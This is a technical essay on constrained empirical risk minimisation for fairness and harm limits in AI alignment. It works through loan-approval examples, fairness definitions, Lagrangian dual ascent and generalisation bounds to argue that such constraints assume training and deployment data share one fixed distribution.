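# Constrained empirical risk minimisation in AI alignment and its assumption of a fixed data distribution

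## What constrained risk minimisation is and what it assumes about the data

Constrained empirical risk minimisation is a way of training machine-learning models. It considers only models whose unwanted behaviour, measured numerically, stays within a fixed limit, and selects the one with the smallest average error on a set of examples. Researchers use it to train classifiers that treat demographic groups alike and language models that stay under a limit on harmful responses. Both uses belong to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human goals, values and ethical principles. Like most of machine learning, the method assumes that the data a model receives in use follow the same distribution as its training data. Under this assumption, a limit met in training also holds in use, apart from sampling error. If the distribution differs, the limit may not hold, and the training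 procedure provides no way to tell whether it will.

### A lender's problem

Suppose a lender wants to automate its loan decisions. It has records of past applications, each containing some features of the applicant (income, age, education, net assets), the group the applicant belongs to, and a label for whether the applicant was creditworthy. The lender chooses a type of model with adjustable numbers, the parameters θ. The model takes in the features and returns "approve" or "refuse", and training adjusts θ to make these decisions match the labels as closely as possible.

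A loss is a number that measures how bad the model's output is on one example. The simplest loss is 0 for a right decision and 1 for a wrong one, though a lender will usually want to count lending to someone who defaults as worse than refusing someone who would have repaid. The lender wants a low average loss over all the applicants it could face. A low loss on past cases is of little use in itself, because the lender already knows how they turned out. A probability distribution D describes the pool of possible applicants by specifying how often each combination of features, group and label occurs. The average loss over D, written L(θ, D), is the risk.

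Nobody can compute L(θ, D), because nobody has D. The lender has a sample of N records z₁, …, z_N from D, and it takes the average over those instead:

L(θ, D) ≈ (1/N) · [loss(θ, z₁) + … + loss(θ, z_N)]

The right-hand side is the empirical risk, and choosing θ to make it small is empirical risk minimisation. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) treats this substitution of the sample average for the true average as central to modern machine learning. For a single model fixed in advance, the law of large numbers justifies the substitution, because the sample average approaches the true average as N grows. That law is not enough when the lender picks a model because it did well on the sample. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) gives the usual condition for this case, uniform convergence, under which the sample average converges to the true one at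 a known rate for every model in the family at once. Both results relate samples from D to averages over D and involve no other distribution.

Suppose the lender's trained model approves 80% of applicants in one group and 40% in another, figures from a worked example in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026). The loss does not penalise this gap, because it counts mistakes and ignores group. Raab (2024), in *Machine Learning and the Multiagent Alignment Problem*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of California, Santa Cruz, traces such disparities to bias in the data, in the family of models or in the objective. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call deleting the group from the records, or "fairness through unawareness", ineffective because the remaining features often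 predict the group.

### Adding the constraint

The constrained problem keeps the objective and attaches a limit to it:

minimise L(θ, D) over θ, subject to V(θ, D) ≤ ε

Here V is the constraint function, which measures the behaviour the lender wants to limit, and the tolerance ε is the largest value of V it will accept. The lender rejects any model with V above ε, however accurate it is. Chamon and colleagues likewise say that an accurate classifier has no practical use if it misses its fairness requirement. The lender cannot know V for the same reason it cannot know L, so it estimates both from its sample, and the estimate of V has its own sampling error.

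The definition of V depends on the complaint. For group fairness, Raab defines V as the variance across groups of some rate, such as the approval rate. In the lender's case the rates are 0.8 and 0.4, their mean is 0.6, and V = (0.2² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.04. With two groups the variance is always a quarter of the squared gap, so a lender willing to accept a gap of ten percentage points would set ε = 0.0025, and ε = 0 would require equal rates. Taturyan and colleagues use the gap itself, here 0.4, which for two groups changes only the scale of ε.

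The template also applies to problems other than loans. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) sets out a version that also covers numerical predictions and numerical sensitive attributes. V can also be a second model trained on labelled examples to detect bad behaviour.

### Three definitions of fairness

Most work on fairness constraints uses one of three definitions. Let Ŷ = 1 if the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and G be the applicant's group, either a or b.

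- Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).
- Equal opportunity means equal true positive rates. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = b).
- Equalised odds means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The equation for equal opportunity must hold, and so must the matching one for people who would default: Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b).

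Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds because they were dissatisfied with demographic parity. A lender can satisfy demographic parity by approving good risks in one group and almost anyone in the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on one group. Demographic parity also rules out a perfect predictor whenever repayment rates differ between groups, whereas a perfect predictor always satisfies equalised odds. However, both of the newer definitions require the true label, Y, which Raab notes may not always be available. For example, a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

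The choice of definition affects profit considerably. Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and classed people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even on applicants with an 82% chance of not defaulting, then computed the most profitable cut-off scores under each constraint, with race as the protected attribute. This method adjusts an existing score after training, whereas constrained training applies the constraint from the start, but both minimise expected loss among the predictors that satisfy the constraint.

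| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cut-off for everybody | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single cut-off for everyone, black applicants who would not default found it much harder to qualify than other non-defaulters. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues do not treat a satisfied constraint as proof of fairness, even on its own data. They construct two situations with quite different causes of disparity that no test based only on predictions, outcomes and group membership can tell apart, and they recommend using such measures to look for possible unfairness.

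All the percentages in the table describe the people in the 2003 sample. The cut-offs equalise rates among those people, and the calculation does not include applicants from any other year.

### The third place where D appears

The constrained problem uses the same distribution D for the average loss in the objective and the limit on V in the constraint. It also implicitly assumes that the data in deployment come from D. The lender expects the solution to perform the same way on its next applicants, which is justified only if they also come from D.

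Separate names make the gap visible. The source distribution S is the distribution of the data used for training and testing. The target distribution T is the distribution that the model meets in deployment. Distribution shift is any difference between them. What the lender has actually solved is the problem with S in both places, and its solution θ* satisfies V(θ*, S) ≤ ε. What it wants is V(θ*, T) ≤ ε. The step between them,

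V(θ*, S) ≤ ε, therefore V(θ*, T) ≤ ε,

holds when S = T and fails as a general rule, as Raab writes out in almost these symbols.

Suppose the trained model approves everyone above a certain income, and 60% of each group in S earns more than that, so demographic parity holds exactly and V = 0. Then a large employer of people in group b closes, and only 40% of that group now earns enough to be approved. The model's parameters have not changed, but the approval rates are now 60% and 40%, and V is 0.01, four times the tolerance of 0.0025. The lender made no mistake in training, and a sample a hundred times larger would not have revealed the risk either, because the extra records would also have come from S. If the closure had affected both groups equally, V would have stayed at 0. Which shifts break a constraint therefore depends on how V is defined.

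Formal guarantees in this field can be narrower than they look. Chamon and colleagues define a successful constrained learner as one that, given enough samples, returns with high probability a model that is close to optimal and exceeds no limit by more than a small margin. They require this "for every distribution". The distribution can be anything, but the model is evaluated on the same distribution that supplied the samples, so the guarantee does not cover distribution shift.

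Their version of the problem gives the objective and each constraint its own distribution, so a constraint can refer, for example, to a subgroup of the population or to inputs that an adversary has tampered with. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) keep this general form in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, and the problem with a single D is a special case of it. In principle, the lender could therefore define the constraint over T. But the learner that Rahimi and colleagues study uses a separate dataset for each distribution, and before deployment the lender normally has no labelled records from T. The assumption of a fixed distribution therefore remains, as an assumption about where the data for the constraint came from.

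### Raab's name for the assumption

Developers can try to correct a misbehaving model by augmenting the data, which means adding or altering training examples, or by filtering the model's outputs. Where these remedies do not suffice, Raab's dissertation says, "leading approaches to the alignment problem" constrain the model by a function V with a threshold ε, in the form given above. Raab calls such measures "present normative" because the norm they impose is specific to a present environment, which D represents. He says their "tacit assumption" is that D will stay fixed.

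The label "present normative" is Raab's own and has not become standard; other authors use "constrained learning" or "fairness constraints". "Leading" is also Raab's judgement, made in March 2024 in a work that argues for a different approach.

The observation about D does not depend on either word, and others make it independently. Taturyan and colleagues note that definitions based on groups and those based on similar individuals both evaluate fairness "relative to a fixed data distribution". Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, had already asked whether a predictor that is fair on a source distribution stays fair on an unknown target within some distance of it. Hardt and colleagues state explicitly that they assume a source distribution throughout. The assumption is therefore more tacit in the formula than in the research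 literature, which has acknowledged it for years.

Raab points out that ordinary risk minimisation also assumes a fixed data distribution, since the θ with the lowest risk on S need not have the lowest risk on T. If the distribution shifts, an unconstrained model may lose accuracy, which the lender will often notice in its accounts. A constrained model may lose the property for which its developers gave up some accuracy, and the lender will not see this unless it keeps measuring V.

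S and T can differ for three reasons. First, the outside world changes. For example, changes in interest rates or employment alter who applies for loans and who can repay them. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) gives the example of a disease becoming more common in one group of a hospital's patients. Second, the lender may use the model in another region or institution, where applicants never resembled those in its records. Third, the model's decisions change the data, because people who learn what gets approved rewrite their applications, adopt habits that improve their chances of approval, or stop applying.

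## Writing the constraint

How much a shift from S to T can hurt the lender depends partly on what the lender chooses before training, starting with what V measures. The simplest measure is the gap between two groups' approval rates, r_a and r_b, in percentage points. *Classification with Fairness Constraints* (2018) instead divides the lower rate by the higher and requires the ratio to be at least τ, a threshold between 0 and 1 that is stricter the closer it is to 1. This fits the template if V is 1 minus the ratio and ε is 1 − τ. A ratio is more informative when approvals are rare. If 2% of one group and 1% of the other get a loan, the gap is only one percentage point, but the first group's approval rate is twice the second's.

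V can also compare groups' error rates, as equalised odds does, or their average losses. Raab restricts average loss to cases where a mistake is as bad for the people affected as for whoever designed the model. Lending is a doubtful case, since refusing a good applicant hurts the applicant more than the lender. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, mention constraints that have nothing to do with fairness, such as limits on churn, the share of cases on which a new model and its predecessor disagree, and on how many customers a company selects for an offer it can afford to make only so often. All these measures are averages, so V can stay under its limit while a few individual outputs are very bad. A pointwise constraint, by contrast, must hold on every input.

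### Learning V from examples

Nobody can write a formula for every unacceptable thing a language model might write. The alternative is to collect examples of a model's behaviour, have people label each one acceptable or unacceptable, and train a second model v to predict the labels. V is then the average of v's scores:

V(θ, D) = average of v(z, output of the model on z), for z drawn from D

The labelled examples came from a separate distribution, which Raab writes as D̃. A limit on a learned V therefore involves two assumptions of a fixed distribution. Deployment inputs must resemble those in D, and the behaviour that v scores must resemble that in D̃.

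The second assumption can fail while the first holds. Suppose v catches 90% of unacceptable outputs of the kinds in D̃ and raises no false alarms. If 4% of outputs are unacceptable, the measured V is 3.6%. If the model later produces a new kind of unacceptable output instead, and v catches only 40% of these, the true rate can double to 8% while the measured V falls to 3.2%. Training alone can cause this, because changing θ changes the outputs, and by the end v may be scoring outputs unlike any that people labelled.

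*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues, 2025) objects more broadly to taking norms from observed human behaviour before deployment. Part of its case comes from survey statistics. The people who supply the judgements are seldom a random sample of those whose norms matter. Some refuse to answer, and those who answer tend to agree with whatever is put to them, or to favour the first or last item on a list. Unlike ordinary sampling error, these errors do not shrink as the sample grows. D̃ can therefore be wrong even before the distribution shifts.

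Rodemann and colleagues add that people react to systems trained on their behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers and assumes those judgements are stable. But a model's earlier answers may influence what people think of later ones. People also break rules they endorse. Most agree that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z, but they choose inconsistently when there are many options, and a model fitted to their choices would reproduce this inconsistency. Rodemann and colleagues recommend "prescriptive" alignment, in which developers state principles in advance, such as a rule that approval rates may differ by at most five percentage points.

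One example compares two methods of picking words from the same language model, GPT2-XL. The first method scored higher on MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human-written text (87.2 to 82.8). The second scored higher on QText, which combines coherence and diversity (89.7 to 82.2). Human evaluators also preferred the second method, 66% of them for coherence and 59% for fluency. This is evidence that resemblance to human text is a poor guide to quality, but not evidence against learning from people's judgements, since those judgements were used to decide which method was better.

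The paper includes a counterargument to its own position, based on performance and cost. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human feedback, outperformed larger models and cost less, and other researchers found similar benefits in summarising text. These results don't answer the objection about bias, but they explain why developers accept the risk. I think a better reply follows from Raab's remark that the undesirable behaviours of language models are far too varied for simple statistics to cover. If no written rule covers a behaviour, developers can only use a learned V or go without one. A written rule also depends on the first assumption, because its V is still an average over D.

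### How large to make ε

The best-known numerical limit in this area is the American four-fifths rule, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission published for hiring. In Xue and colleagues' machine-learning version, the rate of favourable predictions for a minority group must be at least 80% of the rate for the majority group. If the lender applies this rule and approves 42% of the minority group and 50% of the majority group, the ratio is 0.42/0.50 = 0.84, so the model passes. The difference between the two rates is 0.08, so the same model would fail a constraint that limits the difference to ε = 0.05.

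| Approval rates | Ratio (must be at least 0.80) | Gap (must be at most 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 42% | 0.84, passes | 0.08, fails |
| 25% and 21% | 0.84, passes | 0.04, passes |
| 30% and 22% | 0.73, fails | 0.08, fails |
| 5% and 3% | 0.60, fails | 0.02, passes |

Which limit is stricter depends on the majority group's approval rate. The four-fifths rule allows a gap of ten points when that rate is 50%, but only one point when it is 5%. Changes in the data can also affect the ratio and the gap differently. If a recession halves the approval rates from 50% and 42% to 25% and 21%, the ratio stays at 0.84 and the gap shrinks from eight points to four, which is enough to pass. If both rates instead drop by 20 points, the gap stays at eight points and the ratio falls to about 0.73, below the 0.80 limit.

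A limit taken from regulation can change. The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reported in September 2025 that the EEOC would close complaints based only on disparate impact, where a policy looks neutral but puts some groups at a disadvantage. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) reported that on 16 October 2026 the agency sent a rule to the White House for review. The rule would withdraw the interpretive parts of the agency's 1978 guidelines, which probably include the guidance on identifying adverse impact, and the agency planned for it to take effect in January 2027. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act, but they would lose the federal benchmark that many have used for ε.

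If no outside source sets ε, a developer can train at several values and compare how much each reduces performance. *Lagrangian Duality for Constrained Deep Learning* (2020) does this on three datasets, recording accuracy and disparity at each value. On one dataset, a bank's records, the strict constraint reduced disparity considerably with little loss of accuracy.

Setting ε to zero is rarely sensible. Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models*, note that researchers have not agreed on one criterion of fairness and that several criteria often cannot all be met at once. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) finds that the conflict is much milder in practice. If a developer tolerates small differences between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy, large sets of models satisfy all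 three limits. There is also a statistical reason to train to a tighter limit than the one that matters. Xue and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a model that only just meets its limit on a large sample exceeds that limit on the underlying distribution about half the time, even without distribution shift.

### Constraint or fixed penalty

Instead of setting a limit, a developer can add V to the loss with a fixed weight c:

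minimise L(θ, D) + c · V(θ, D)

Adding a penalty to the loss is popular because any ordinary training program can minimise the resulting sum. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that this is the wrong default when the requirement must be met.

One of their objections is that c does not specify a level of V. Suppose the lender's gap g would be 0.4 without any penalty, and that narrowing it adds a(0.4 − g)² to the loss, where a depends on the applicants. Minimising a(0.4 − g)² + c·g gives

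g = 0.4 − c/(2a)

A weight of 0.7 produces a gap of 0.05 when a = 1 and 0.225 when a = 2. The lender does not know a, so it has to train, measure the gap, adjust c and train again. If it later retrains on applicants with a different a, the old weight will give a different gap. The constraint g ≤ 0.05 gives a gap of 0.05 whether a is 1 or 2.

Ramirez and colleagues tried this on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tested 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between roughly 50% and 54%, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then used a method that raises the weight when the model violates the constraint and lowers it when the model satisfies the constraint with room to spare. This method hit the target with 15 of 20 settings of its tuning parameter and reached 84% accuracy, against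 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might well find a weight that works. The experiment was small, with training runs of about five seconds, so it illustrates the tuning problem but doesn't show how bad it is for large models.

For some problems, no penalty weight gives the right solution. Their example is to minimise cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, where the loss, cos x, is about 0.87. The penalised version minimises cos x + c · sin x, whose graph is an arch over the whole interval, so its lowest point is always at one end. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, as if there were no limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 but the loss has risen to 1. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no value of c puts the minimum at π/6. This happens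 because the problem is not convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and training a neural network is seldom a convex problem either.

Their remaining argument concerns accountability. Others can check and dispute a stated ε, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering the weight c also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. A stated limit is also useful when the data distribution shifts, because a limit of 0.05 can still be used to judge the model on new data, even if the model no longer meets it. A new measurement can't be compared with a weight of 0.7 in this way.

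Penalties still have advantages. For convex problems, the right weight recovers the constrained solution, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. Nabi and colleagues derive a similar result under smoothness assumptions for predictors that can be any function, not just one type of network, and they give explicit formulas for the solution under several fairness criteria. However, the weight in their result depends on the data distribution, so it too is right only for the distribution that supplied the data. A penalty also suits a lender that wants a smaller gap but has no particular number in mind, because a hard limit would impose an arbitrary cutoff. Constrained training can also be difficult, because developers estimate the constraint from small batches of data and the process may oscillate or fail to converge.

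Ramirez and colleagues say that a constraint met in training may be violated on unseen examples, and that a requirement imposed through a penalty may not hold up any better. Their argument for constraints is strong when a requirement comes with a number, but it concerns specifying and checking the requirement. They do not claim that constraints transfer better to new data.

### Stand-ins for counted rates

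Both approaches usually rely on gradients. A gradient measures how much a quantity changes when each parameter changes very slightly, and training uses it to decide how to change θ. An approval rate has no useful gradient because it is based on a count. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 applicants a score f(x) and approves those with scores above 0. A tiny change in θ shifts the scores slightly but almost never moves anyone across 0, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. If one applicant does cross, the rate jumps by 0.001 and the gradient is undefined at that point. The gradient therefore can't guide training towards closing the gap.

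Developers therefore replace the count with a function that changes gradually. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015) used a measure of unfairness in the decision boundary, the line between approval and refusal. They reported fine control over fairness, often with a small loss of accuracy. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (2020) describes two substitutes. The linear one replaces "1 if f(x) is above 0" with the score f(x), so the constraint compares average scores between groups. The convex-concave one uses min(0, f(x)), which measures how far refused applicants fall below the cut-off and treats all approved applicants alike.

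A model can satisfy both substitutes and still have very unequal approval rates, as eight invented applicants show:

| Group | Scores | Average of f(x) | Average of min(0, f(x)) | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 1, 1, −3 | 0 | −0.75 | 75% |
| b | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | −0.75 | 25% |

The groups are equal under either substitute, so the constraint appears to hold exactly, but the real gap is 50 percentage points. The linear substitute can also show a gap where there is none. If one group scores 1, 1, −1, −1 and the other 5, 5, −1, −1, the model approves half of each, but the average scores are 0 and 2. Training on the linear substitute would reduce accuracy to remove a difference that has no effect on who gets a loan.

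*Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) warns of both errors and proposes a training method that uses the substitute only where necessary, with guarantees that apply to the original count. Developers who use a substitute throughout again depend on a fixed distribution. The lender may find in its records that whenever average scores differ by less than 0.1, approval rates differ by less than 0.05. That relationship depends on how scores are spread among the applicants in S, and a few extreme scores among new applicants can break it. Counting approvals needs no gradient, so the lender can measure the real rate directly after training.

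## Solving the constrained problem

A lender that adds a fixed penalty to its loss has to guess the weight. The usual way to solve the constrained problem keeps the same sum but adjusts the weight during training. The adjustable weight is the Lagrange multiplier λ, and the sum is the Lagrangian:

L(θ, S) + λ · (V(θ, S) − ε)

The bracket is the violation, which is positive when the model exceeds the limit and negative when there is slack. Training starts from λ = 0 and alternates two steps:

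1. Hold λ fixed and choose the θ that makes the Lagrangian smallest. This is an ordinary training problem without constraints.
2. Measure the new model's violation, multiply it by a step size η and add the result to λ. If this takes λ below zero, set it to zero.

While the model violates the limit, λ rises and V gets more weight in the next round. When the model is below the limit, λ falls. This procedure is called dual ascent because the second step updates λ to increase the dual function d(λ), the smallest value the Lagrangian can take at a given λ. Developers also use it to train language models under a harm limit.

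### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its loss is (θ − 1)², and the limit is θ ≤ 0.5. Without the limit the best θ would be 1. The Lagrangian is (θ − 1)² + λ(θ − 0.5). Setting its derivative, 2(θ − 1) + λ, to zero gives θ = 1 − λ/2. With a step size of 1, the first four rounds are:

| Round | λ | θ | Violation | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
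| 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |

The violation halves every round as θ approaches 0.5 and λ approaches 1. Every model along the way slightly exceeds the limit, so a developer who stops early gets a model that still violates the constraint.

The final λ is the rate at which the loss rises as the limit tightens. At θ = 0.5 the loss is 0.25. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.3, the loss rises by 0.24 to 0.49. Multiplying λ by the change in the limit gives an estimated increase of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. This is a little low because λ rises as the limit tightens, from 1 at a limit of 0.5 to 1.4 at 0.3.

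Multipliers can also show where a model is weak. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, trained an image classifier to fit its training images perfectly, with a separate constraint for each of 100 classes. Across classes, the final multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's error on new images. The training errors could not show this, because the model had fitted every class.

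A positive multiplier at the solution also means that the model is exactly at its limit on S, since any slack would have pushed λ down. If V is higher on the target distribution T, the lender's model will exceed the limit there. A stricter limit in training would leave a margin, and the multiplier gives approximately how much the loss would rise per unit of margin. But that figure is also an estimate from S, and the margin the lender needs depends on T.

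### Fair classification as a series of weighted problems

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) showed in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that, for many fairness constraints, the first step of dual ascent is ordinary classification with some mistakes weighted more heavily than others, so it needs no special software. One such constraint is their version of demographic parity, which allows each group's approval rate to differ from the overall rate by at most ε.

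Suppose the lender has two groups of equal size, group a's approval rate is too high, and the multiplier on that constraint has reached 0.1. The Lagrangian then adds 0.1 to the cost of approving anyone in group a and subtracts 0.1 from the cost of approving anyone in group b. A mistake, which used to cost 1 in every case, now costs:

| Applicant | Right decision | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
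| Group a, would repay | Approve | 0.9 |
| Group a, would default | Refuse | 1.1 |
| Group b, would repay | Approve | 1.1 |
| Group b, would default | Refuse | 0.9 |

Any learning algorithm that accepts weighted examples can train on these costs. The new classifier will approve fewer people in group a and more in group b. The lender then measures the approval rates again, updates the multipliers, recalculates the costs and trains another classifier. If the multiplier went above 1, refusing would have a lower cost than approving even for people in group a who would repay, so the algorithm would treat "refuse" as their correct label.

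The procedure returns the classifiers from every round, and the lender draws one at random to decide each case. Agarwal and colleagues cap the sum of the multipliers at a number B and stop when the average of the rounds is within ν of a solution. Apart from sampling error, the randomised classifier's error rate is then at most 2ν above the lowest possible under the constraint, and it exceeds the limit by at most (1 + 2ν)/B. With ν = 0.01 and B = 10, the guarantee allows an excess of about ten percentage points, which is useless for a five-point limit. Raising B to 100 reduces the excess to about one point, but the maximum number of rounds grows with B², so the procedure may take a hundred times as long.

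The tolerance ε in this method limits how far each group's rate may differ from the overall rate, so two groups may differ from each other by up to 2ε. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, notes this for the AIF360 software toolkit's version. A lender that wants a gap of at most five percentage points between groups should therefore set ε to 0.025.

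Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, covering American incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations. They trained on three-quarters of each dataset and measured error and disparity on the rest. On every dataset except the Dutch one, removing most of the disparity reduced accuracy only slightly. Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting scores after training reduced disparity to a level statistically indistinguishable from zero, but sometimes with more errors. Their method also requires the lender to know each applicant's group when it makes the decision, whereas the reductions approach needs this information only during training. *Fair Regression* (2019) extends the reductions approach to models that predict a number.

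A randomised classifier can give two identical applicants different answers, which a lender may not want. Agarwal and colleagues suggest instead trying a grid of fixed multipliers and keeping the single classifier with the best trade-off. On test data it performed about as well as the randomised classifier. However, the grid is practical only when there are few constraints. With four groups, it has three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which they consider too many to search.

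### Why the solution may be a mixture

Dual ascent sometimes cannot settle on a single model. Ramirez and colleagues' example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, shows why. The solution is x = π/6, but neither a fixed nor an adjustable weight λ on the constraint reaches it. While λ is below 1, x stays at π/2, which violates the constraint, so λ rises. Once λ passes 1, x jumps to 0, which satisfies the constraint with room to spare, so λ falls. As a result, λ hovers around 1 and x keeps jumping between 0 and π/2.

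If x spends half its time at each end, sin x averages 0.5, which is exactly the limit, and the loss also averages 0.5. A random choice between the two ends therefore meets the limit on average and has a lower average loss than the best single solution. But half the time it picks a solution that violates the limit by the largest possible amount.

The highest value of the dual function here is 0.5, at λ = 1, and the constrained minimum is 0.87. The difference, 0.37, is the duality gap. The worked example with (θ − 1)² has no gap, because the dual function reaches 0.25 at λ = 1, which equals the loss at the solution. Convex problems generally have no gap as long as some value of θ satisfies the limit with room to spare.

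In *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018) describe the alternation as a game in which one player chooses θ to lower the Lagrangian and the other chooses λ to raise it. They construct a problem in which no single pair of choices satisfies both players, so the usual algorithms have no solution to converge to. A suitable mixture of models still exists, and they prove that it never needs more than m + 1 models, where m is the number of constraints. In practice, they save a model at regular intervals during training, measure each one's loss and violations, and solve a small linear problem to find the best mixture. Keeping the mixture small matters for large networks, because a random choice among thousands of them would be unusable.

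Cotter and colleagues also address constraints that count decisions and so have no useful gradient. The θ step needs a gradient, but the λ step needs only the value of V. They therefore use a smooth stand-in for the count in the θ step and the real count in the λ step, so the real count still determines how much weight the constraint gets.

They tested this on census records, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. For women, men, black people and white people separately, the true positive rate had to be at least 95% of the overall true positive rate. The results on test data were:

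| Training method | Error | Women | Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.2% | 89.5% | 81.6% |
| Stand-in for both steps | 15.5% | 106% | 111% |
| Stand-in for θ, real count for λ | 14.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

The last two columns show each group's true positive rate as a share of the overall rate. Both constrained methods used a mixture of three models. Using the stand-in for both steps overshot the requirement and increased the error by 1.3 percentage points. The two-player method had the same error as the unconstrained model. It reached 95.0% for both groups on the training data but fell slightly short on the test data. The theory doesn't predict the two-player method's advantage in accuracy, because the guarantee compares the mixture's loss only with models that satisfy the stricter stand-in. The evidence for that advantage comes from the experiment, which used linear models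 on one dataset.

### How close the sample problem comes to the true one

A developer who solves the constrained problem on a sample wants to know how far the answer is from the solution on the whole distribution. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, stated that solving the problem on a large enough sample works whenever unconstrained learning does. Chamon and colleagues later gave a counterexample in which the better of two candidate models meets two limits exactly. On any sample, random noise pushes one of the two averages slightly over its limit, so the developer rejects the better model however much data they collect, even though its loss is half the other's.

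Both papers recommend solving the empirical dual problem instead, which means finding the λ that maximises the dual function computed from the sample. Chamon and Ribeiro's result covers convex losses, even when the model is a neural network and the problem in θ is not convex. It rests on four assumptions, which the later paper states as follows:

- The loss and the constraint function change at most M times as fast as the model's output.
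- For every model in the family at once, sample averages are within ζ of the true averages. This ζ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.
- The family is rich enough to contain, for any average of its members, a model within a distance ν.
- Some model satisfies every limit with a margin of at least ξ, both on the distribution and on the sample.

The solution's value then differs from the true constrained minimum by at most

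(1 + Δ) · (M · ν + ζ)

where Δ is the size of the multipliers. The error has three sources: too little data (ζ), too limited a model (ν), and a limit that is hard to meet (Δ). With M = 1, ν = 0.01 and ζ = 0.02, the bound is 0.06 if Δ is 1 and 0.33 if Δ is 10. A hard limit makes only the loss less certain. At the best multiplier, at least one model that minimises the Lagrangian exceeds the limit by no more than ζ, whatever the value of Δ.

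Non-convex losses, such as counts of decisions, could produce a duality gap like the one in the cosine example. Chamon and colleagues prove that for classification the gap disappears if no single input has positive probability and the underlying space of functions allows splicing, which means using one function for some inputs and another for the rest. In the cosine example, the only way to combine the two ends was to choose between them at random. A lender could apply one rule to half its applicants and a different rule to the other half, with each half typical of the whole in both loss and V. This deterministic rule gives the same averages as a random choice. A real network can only approximate such a spliced function, so ν remains in the bound. Records made up entirely of categories, such as income band and level of education, violate the condition on inputs because many applicants share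 the same entries.

The bound has no term for the distance between S and T, so it does not cover distribution shift either.

### Exact equality

These results cover limits of the form V ≤ ε but not exact equalities, such as identical approval rates. Requiring the squared gap between the rates to be at most zero doesn't solve this, because no model can satisfy that limit with room to spare, as the fourth assumption requires. Barthakur and Chamon extend the theory to equalities by allowing the multiplier to be negative, so that it can push the gap in either direction, and by making the stronger assumption that some model can still meet the required values exactly if they are shifted slightly in any direction. Their error bound has an extra term for how far θ has to move to turn a model that nearly satisfies the equalities into one that satisfies them exactly.

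They trained models for demographic parity on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, using ten random splits into training and test data. Exact equality gave the lowest disparity. A tolerance of 0.0001 did about as well, but 0.01 left noticeably more disparity. In practice, exact constraints mainly save the developer from having to search for a tolerance. The equality still holds only on the training sample, and the test sets showed some disparity even with exact constraints.

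### Sample size depends on the distribution

Rahimi and colleagues argue that guarantees "for every distribution", such as the one from Chamon and colleagues, are narrower than the wording suggests. The bound contains Δ, which can be as large as the maximum loss divided by the margin ξ, and ξ depends on the distribution. The lender may easily find a model with a gap well below five points in one population, while in another even the fairest useful model may barely meet the limit.

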